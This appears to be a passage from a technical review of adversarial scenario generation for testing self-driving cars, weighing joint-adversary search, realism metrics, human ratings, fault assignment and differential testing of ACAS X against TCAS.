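Fifty orders within ten minutes would also have been practically impossible under a model of independent customers. If the street normally produces one order an hour, at random times, the chance is roughly 1 in 10¹⁰³ (a natural log-probability of about −238). But if one ten-minute period in a billion contains an organised stunt of this kind, the log-probability is about −21. The score therefore depends almost entirely on how often people organise such stunts, which can't be estimated from records of ordinary orders.

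This source calls for a true joint adversary, whose members share a plan and perhaps a signal. The tester can write the probability of a scene as a mixture:

p(scene) = (1 − ε) × p(scene | ordinary behaviour) + ε × p(scene | planned behaviour)

Here ε is the share of scenes in which somebody has planned an attack. The adversary should have only the abilities of real conspirators. Fraudsters can agree on roles beforehand and watch the victim's car, but they can't go back and try a better moment, as a search that replays random seeds can. Somebody staging a crash for money presumably wants to survive it and make the victim look responsible, so the attackers' reward should penalise severe impacts and obvious rule-breaking. Wachi's personal reward would suit these attackers quite well.

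### What remains of the objection to joint control

Real populations do sometimes coordinate, but joint searches probably produce coordinated failures far too often. Among US crashes with at least two vehicles, 8.0% involved three or more. Wang and colleagues' rate of multiple collisions was 43.6% without their ban on contact and zero with it. The measures differ, since their rate counts collisions with the tested car, while the third vehicle in a real crash may hit only the second. Even so, 43.6% looks much too high and zero is too low.

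Before discarding a squeeze as orchestrated, an engineer can look for something in the scene that would have prompted all the drivers, such as debris or a failed traffic light. The engineer can then add that cause to the simulator, let the drivers respond for themselves and see whether the failure still happens. If no common cause fits, the timing must come from luck or a plan. Neither is a good explanation for a squeeze that depends on split-second timing between strangers, or on knowing what the tested car will do next, so the objection properly applies to these failures.

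How often vehicles fail together will change as automated cars become more common. Human drivers differ in skill, mood and eyesight, but a robotaxi may be near dozens of cars that run the same software and wait in the same queue for help. A model fitted to today's mostly human traffic will tend to underestimate how often such cars stop together.

It is hard to estimate from the record how often real agents fail together. If a tester counts the December blackout as the only fleet stoppage of its kind in one year of operation at that scale, a standard 95% interval for the underlying rate runs from about one stoppage in 40 years to between five and six a year. Testers could narrow this range by using records of past power cuts to estimate how often the cause occurs, then simulating how the fleet would respond to each one.

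No such shortcut exists for ε. The number of planned attacks depends on whether the attackers gain from them, how easily the police catch the planners and how much attention the last attack received. The tested system can also affect it, since a car that always yields in the same way is an easier target once people notice. A developer may have to treat planned attacks as a security requirement, deciding which ones the car must withstand and testing those with full joint control, regardless of how often they have happened.

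## How found failures are judged realistic or fair

Few studies that generate dangerous scenes estimate how often those scenes would occur. Most researchers support claims of realism by comparing the generated driving with recordings or asking people to rate it. Others argue that frequency is the wrong test, because a crash that a competent driver would have avoided reveals a fault even if it almost never happens.

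### Distances from recorded driving

*Generative AI for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025), a survey, reports that researchers commonly measure realism by similarity to reference data. Some studies measure the distance between a generated path and the recorded one, and others compare distributions of speed, acceleration or time to collision.

Testers can compare two distributions with the Wasserstein distance, which is zero when the two are identical. For a single quantity with the same number of samples in each set, the tester sorts both sets, pairs the values in order and averages the gaps. If three generated cars drive at 10, 12 and 15 metres per second and three recorded cars at 11, 12 and 17, the gaps are 1, 0 and 2, so the distance is 1.

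*Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment* (Nie, Mei and colleagues, 2025) applies this distance to acceleration, speed and yaw rate (how fast a vehicle turns). The paper's system, SAGE, turns one vehicle in a recorded scene into an attacker, and a tester can shift the attacker's behaviour from realistic to aggressive with a weight between 0 and 1. Wang and colleagues later used the same measures for KG-ASG. The table compares SAGE and KG-ASG with CAT, which picks the candidate path most likely to hit the tested car, and KING, which adjusts the attacker's path step by step towards a collision. In every case the tested car replayed a recorded path.

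| Method | Attack success | Acceleration distance | Speed distance | Yaw distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAGE, weight 0 | 16.26% | 1.459 | 9.313 | 0.054 |
| SAGE, weight 0.5 | 50.41% | 1.521 | 8.471 | 0.079 |
| SAGE, weight 1 | 76.15% | 2.098 | 8.088 | 0.184 |
| CAT | 94.85% | 1.556 | 7.233 | 0.225 |
| KING | 40.85% | 0.972 | 255.5 | 0.098 |
| KG-ASG | 92.60% | 2.223 | 0.886 | 0.233 |

The three distances often give different rankings. KING has the smallest acceleration distance and by far the largest speed distance. As SAGE becomes more aggressive, its acceleration and yaw distances grow but its speed distance shrinks, so its most aggressive setting would look the most realistic if judged on speed alone.

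SAGE does worse than some rivals on these distances. Nie and colleagues suggest that this is because it finds coherent but statistically rare scenes, which may be true. But if a small distance is evidence of realism and a large one is evidence of useful rarity, no distance could be evidence against the method.

KG-ASG's speed distance is about a ninth of SAGE's at full weight. Wang and colleagues took the other methods' figures from other papers, without access to all the random seeds and filtering details. They warn against reading the table as a strict ranking. CAT and KG-ASG both choose among 32 candidate paths from similar prediction models, so some of the large gap between them may come from how each team processed the data.

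### Two perfectly synchronised cars

These distances would miss an orchestrated failure even if every team calculated them identically. Suppose that in recorded traffic two neighbouring cars accelerate and brake independently, and that each car's acceleration follows a normal distribution. A generator then produces two cars whose accelerations each follow that same distribution but are always equal to each other.

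Each generated car brakes by more than two standard deviations about 2.3% of the time, just as each recorded car does, so the acceleration distance is zero for both cars. The speed and yaw-rate distances are also zero if the generated cars' speeds and yaw rates match the recordings. But the generated cars both brake this hard at the same moment about once in 44 moments, compared with about once in 1,930 for the recorded cars.

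A joint measure would treat the two accelerations at one moment as a single point. The recorded points form a round cloud, while the generated points all lie on a diagonal line. Along that line, the generated points have a standard deviation of √2 where the recorded points have 1. Across it, they have 0 where the recorded points have 1. The version of the Wasserstein distance that averages squared gaps is then

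√((√2 − 1)² + (0 − 1)²) ≈ 1.08

in units of one car's standard deviation.

SAGE's other realism checks have the same limitation. They penalise a path for acceleration above roughly 7 metres per second squared, sharp turns and spinning almost on the spot. The van, the close follower and the braking car in the boxed-in scene could each pass these checks.

In traffic, a joint measure would compare whole scenes and could include the gaps between vehicles, the delay between one driver braking and the next, and how often a neighbour gives way. A tester could also swap each car's neighbour for one from a similar scene, which preserves each car's behaviour but removes any link between the cars. The difference between the original and swapped data shows how strongly the cars depend on each other, and the tester can check whether that dependence is stronger in generated traffic than in recordings.

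Joint measures need far more data. With three cars and three quantities each, a point has nine dimensions, and halving the sampling error of a Wasserstein distance then takes roughly 2⁹ = 512 times as many samples. The distance also averages over all scenes, so if one generated scene in 1,000 contains a squeeze, the other 999 will dominate the result. The tester would therefore have to compare the failures separately with similar tight situations, which are scarce in the recordings.

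This kind of comparison is already practical for a single pair of road users. *Generating Realistic Safety-Critical Scenarios for Vehicle-Pedestrian Interactions* (2026) trained a car and a pedestrian together on 336 recorded conflicts, refined them in the CARLA simulator and generated 198,157 encounters. The median shortest time to collision was 2.01 seconds in both the recorded and the generated data, and the quartiles differed by no more than 0.02 seconds.

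The researchers also mapped how likely a pedestrian was to yield at each combination of distance and walking speed. In both the simulated and real data, the probability was above 80% for slow pedestrians three to five metres from the car and below 20% for fast ones more than 13 metres away. Simulated pedestrians who ignored the car would fail this comparison, however naturally they walked. But the real data came from the same collection of recordings the agents learned from, so the match does not show that they would behave realistically elsewhere.

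Rahmani and colleagues distinguish matching the statistics of real traffic from reacting plausibly to whatever the tested car does. Even a perfect match to recorded traffic doesn't guarantee plausible reactions, and a failure search depends heavily on them. If the tested car signals and starts to move left, for example, the result depends on whether the van's driver would let it in, and the recording may contain no such attempt.

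### Asking people whether a scene looks real

People see the whole scene, so they might notice odd timing that measures of single vehicles miss. Liu, Guo and colleagues showed 30 licensed drivers 40 videos of ScenGE's scenes in random order, five for each of its eight traffic situations. The 1,200 ratings averaged 4.765 out of 5 for plausibility and 4.934 for danger.

The researchers report no ratings for recorded traffic, or for the same scenes without the coordinated background vehicles, so we can't tell whether the average of 4.765 is high. An average that close to 5 means that at least three-quarters of the ratings were the maximum, so the scale could barely separate good scenes from excellent ones. Rating the single-adversary versions too would have shown whether viewers noticed the coordination.

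The study of cars and pedestrians did include controls. Fifty-one people with a background in transport engineering or a related field watched 12 unlabelled videos, four from each of three sources: real paths replayed in the simulator, the trained agents, and CARLA's standard controller. The researchers excluded seven participants whose ratings seemed inattentive or biased. Among the remaining 44, each of the trained agents' videos averaged between 3.96 and 4.08, and each of the standard controller's averaged between 2.29 and 2.57. The highest-rated real video averaged 4.37.

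The trained agents' average score differed from the real one by only 0.010 points, with a 95% interval from −0.181 to 0.162, well inside the half-point margin the researchers had set for equivalence. Removing raters who gave nearly every video the same high score probably widened the gap to the standard controller, but is unlikely to explain all of its roughly 1.6 points, so the viewers could evidently recognise unrealistic behaviour. However, they were watching one car and one pedestrian who had both learned to avoid a collision, so the result is weak evidence about whether people can spot three vehicles coordinating to cause one.

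No recorded scene in that study averaged as high a rating as the generated scenes did in ScenGE's own study. The two studies used different viewers and questions, so this does not show that ScenGE's traffic is more realistic than recorded traffic. A realism score needs a control, such as recorded scenes rated by the same viewers.

The wording of the question also matters. *From Particles to Perils* (2026) asked 30 experienced drivers to rate the paths of the surrounding vehicles in 12 videos of generated safety violations, and to explain any rating below neutral. Such explanations could show whether a viewer objected to one driver's swerve or to the timing of several drivers' moves. In *Text2Scenario* (2025), people agreed less about whether driving was rational than about whether a scene matched its description, which the researchers attribute to differences in driving experience.

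Viewers are poorly placed to judge how rare a scene is. Someone who drives an hour a day for 30 years experiences about 7.9 million five-second periods. If a squeeze occurs in one period in a million, that driver will meet it about eight times. At one in 100 million or one in 10 billion, the driver will probably never meet it and can't tell the two rates apart, even though the estimated risk from the squeeze would differ by a factor of 100.

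### What a staged test can establish

In ScenGE's closed-road tests, the real vehicle failed in 73.3% of the pedestrian runs and 60% of the scooter runs. This is strong evidence that the hazards are physically possible and that the vehicle handled them badly, especially since Liu, Guo and colleagues had made the tests easier to keep them safe, for example by limiting the vehicle's speed.

With only 15 runs of each, the 95% intervals are wide, at roughly 45% to 92% for the pedestrian and 32% to 84% for the scooter. The tests also measure only one of the two numbers that a crash rate requires:

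rate of failure = rate at which the situation arises × chance of failure once it arises

The test has a pedestrian step out like this once in every run, so the results do not show how often it happens on real roads.

### Avoidable failures as faults

Supporters of joint control can answer that a developer need not know the first number. If a competent driver would have avoided the crash, the car did something wrong, and the developer can fix it. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026), a benchmark for driving systems, similarly does not require its simulated traffic to behave perfectly, because a robust planner should also cope with unexpected driving. It reports collisions in which the tested planner was at fault.

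This argument depends on how fault is decided. STARS relies on its rule that attackers lose points for lane changes and harsh moves, and Liu, Mu and colleagues blame the tested car for the crashes that remain. Blaming the car that crashed while overtaking between two attackers seems right, because it could have stayed behind them.

However, the rule covers only what the attackers did, not what the tested car could have done. In the boxed-in scene, the van holds its lane, the car behind closes up gently, and the car ahead could brake just below the limit. None of them incurs a penalty, yet the tested car may have had no way out. An attacker also loses points for a lane change even when there is plenty of room, so the search learns to avoid scenes in which the tested car mishandles a legal merge. The penalty does not apply to ordinary background cars, whose mistakes may contribute to a crash.

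A more formal approach sets out each driver's duties. Liu, Mu and colleagues suggest adding more traffic rules to their reward and cite Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a model by Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua. Its best-known rule gives the minimum gap that a following car must keep:

gap = v_r × ρ + a × ρ² / 2 + (v_r + a × ρ)² / (2b) − v_f² / (2B)

Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear driver's response time. The rule assumes the worst case, in which the rear car accelerates at a until its driver responds and then brakes at only b, while the front car brakes at its maximum, B. If the result is negative, the required gap is zero.

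Under this rule, the boxed-in crash is the tested car's fault if it followed the car ahead too closely, whatever the van was doing. A car that kept the required gap could stop without needing the left lane. If the car behind also kept its gap, it could stop too, so the squeeze would work only if the rear driver broke the rule. Blame under the model thus doesn't depend on whether the three drivers coordinated. The model also requires a driver to avoid a crash that someone else causes, if the driver can do so without causing another.

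The verdict depends on the assumed numbers. At 30 metres per second, with a response time of half a second, a = 2 and B = 8 metres per second squared, the required gap is about 79 metres if b is 4 and about 39 metres if b is 6. A car following at 50 metres is therefore at fault only if b is 4. The gap rule also applies to only one pair of vehicles at a time. A careful driver who noticed the van alongside and the car closing from behind would probably drop back further than the rule requires, because the van would block a swerve and the car behind would make hard braking risky.

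### Searching for a way out

A tester can check whether the car could have escaped instead of assigning blame. In *Generating and Characterizing Scenarios for Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Ghodsi, Hari and colleagues (2021) start shortly before a crash and work out every position the tested car could reach in the next half second, given its limits on steering and acceleration. They discard positions that are off the road or overlap another vehicle, then repeat the process from each remaining position. If no escape path remains, they move the start back another half second. The critical time is how long before the crash the car had to act, measured from the latest start that leaves an escape path.

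The method also counts the safe paths and measures how much steering and braking they require. In three published examples, the difficulty score was 1.68 for a scene with one attacker and an open lane on the other side, 2.58 for a scene with one attacker ahead and one behind, and 3.61 for a similar scene next to the edge of the road, which resembles the boxed-in scene. Of 630 simulations with one or two attackers, 208 ended in a crash. The researchers estimate that an ideal system could have avoided more than 90% of these crashes by acting about two seconds earlier.

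The critical time describes an ideal case because its calculation uses the other vehicles' future paths. Suppose the critical time is two seconds before impact, but the car ahead begins to brake only one second before impact. A safe path exists, but only a driver who knew about the braking in advance would have taken it. A fairer test would compare the critical time with when the danger first became visible, and allow for reaction time.

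Ghodsi and colleagues also keep the other vehicles on their original paths while they look for a way the car could have escaped. This can make the crash look less avoidable than it was, because a van that would have made room stays where it is, or more avoidable, because an attacker that would have followed the car into the next lane drives past. They describe a slower version in which the other vehicles can react, but it needs much more memory and is harder to scale.

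### Re-running a crash with another driver

A tester can replace the tested car with a model of a competent driver and rerun the scene. This reference driver removes some of the foresight, because it can respond only to what it observes. Xiao and colleagues used one to decide which of the crashes they found were avoidable.

Orchestrated failures can make the reference-driver check unreliable. A search that has tuned three vehicles to one car's habits may produce a crash only if that car reaches a particular place within a half-second window. If a reference driver from the same starting point would arrive at a random moment within a five-second range, it would avoid the crash about nine times out of ten through timing alone. The tester would then record the crash as avoidable, although the reference driver never faced the same conflict.

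One remedy is to let the original car drive until shortly before the crash, then have the reference driver take over at the same position and speed. The tester can repeat this from one, two and three seconds before impact. If the reference driver avoids the crash only when it takes over three seconds before impact, the tester can also check whether anything visible at that moment would have given a real driver a reason to act. Any other vehicles that respond to the reference driver should use an ordinary behaviour model, since the trained attackers may simply follow the reference driver.

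### Failures that a baseline survives

Differential adaptive stress testing, the paired search that compared ACAS X with TCAS, looks for such contrasts from the start. When both runs end, Lee and colleagues reward the search according to the two outcomes, where R is the bonus for a failure and d₁ and d₂ are the miss distances of the tested system and the baseline:

| Tested system | Baseline | Reward at the end |
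|---|---|---|
| Fails | Survives | R + d₂ |
| Fails | Fails | 0 |
| Survives | Survives | d₂ − d₁ |
| Survives | Fails | −R − d₁ |

The search also receives the log-probabilities of both runs, so it prefers likely disturbances.

One encounter illustrates how ACAS X can fail where TCAS does not. Two aircraft were approaching each other vertically, both at more than 70 feet per second. ACAS X told both to level off, but they could not do so in time and crossed in altitude. It then strengthened its instructions in the same directions, which brought them back together. With TCAS, which issued no instruction, the aircraft passed safely.

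That encounter had a density of only 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁹, yet it exposes a real weakness. Lee and colleagues trace it to ACAS X's habit of alerting later than TCAS, which reduces unnecessary alerts but can be a disadvantage when aircraft climb or descend fast. In one set of 293,101 simulated encounters, ACAS X alerted 121,267 aircraft and TCAS alerted 252,656. ACAS X's probability of near mid-air collision was also 17% to 54% lower than TCAS's across all three safety comparisons. TCAS avoided this failure, so it was avoidable, but removing it by making ACAS X alert earlier might make the system worse overall.

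A baseline's success is also weaker evidence than it seems. Once the two systems give different instructions, the aircraft are in different states, and the same seed can produce different pilot behaviour in each simulator. TCAS may therefore succeed partly because its pilots behaved differently. In another case, ACAS X failed and TCAS did not, but the researchers doubted whether aircraft could normally reach the starting positions.

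A differential search gives no bonus for a fault that both systems share. The developers of both TCAS and ACAS X were working on the three-aircraft coordination flaw, so a differential search between the two could easily have missed it, although it was one of the most useful results of the ordinary search.

### Which uses need a probability

How much a tester needs to know about frequency depends on what the test is for.

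| Purpose | Must the failure be avoidable? | Is a probability needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Finding faults to debug | Yes | Not to identify a fault, but to decide whether a costly fix is worthwhile |
| Finding where a new version is worse than the old one | The old version's survival is partial evidence | Not to list the cases |
| Deciding which of two systems is safer overall | No | Yes |
| Estimating a crash rate | No | Yes |

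Counting faults is a poor way to compare systems because it ignores how often each fault occurs. Suppose one car fails in ten kinds of scene, each of which occurs once in a billion hours, and another fails in a single kind that occurs once in a million hours. A search would find ten times as many kinds of failure in the first car, but the second would crash 100 times as often. A crash rate must also include unavoidable crashes if it is meant to measure how often people will be hurt.

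The case for judging failures by whether they were avoidable is strongest in debugging, where a failure's probability matters only if the fix has side effects. Suppose a change prevents a crash that happens once in a billion hours but causes one needless emergency stop every 10,000 hours. That is 100,000 needless stops for each crash prevented, and if one in 50,000 of them leads to a rear-end collision, the change causes two crashes for every one it prevents. This calculation doesn't matter if a developer can correct the fault without changing how the car drives elsewhere. In that case, the developer should fix an avoidable failure even if several agents had to act together to expose it.
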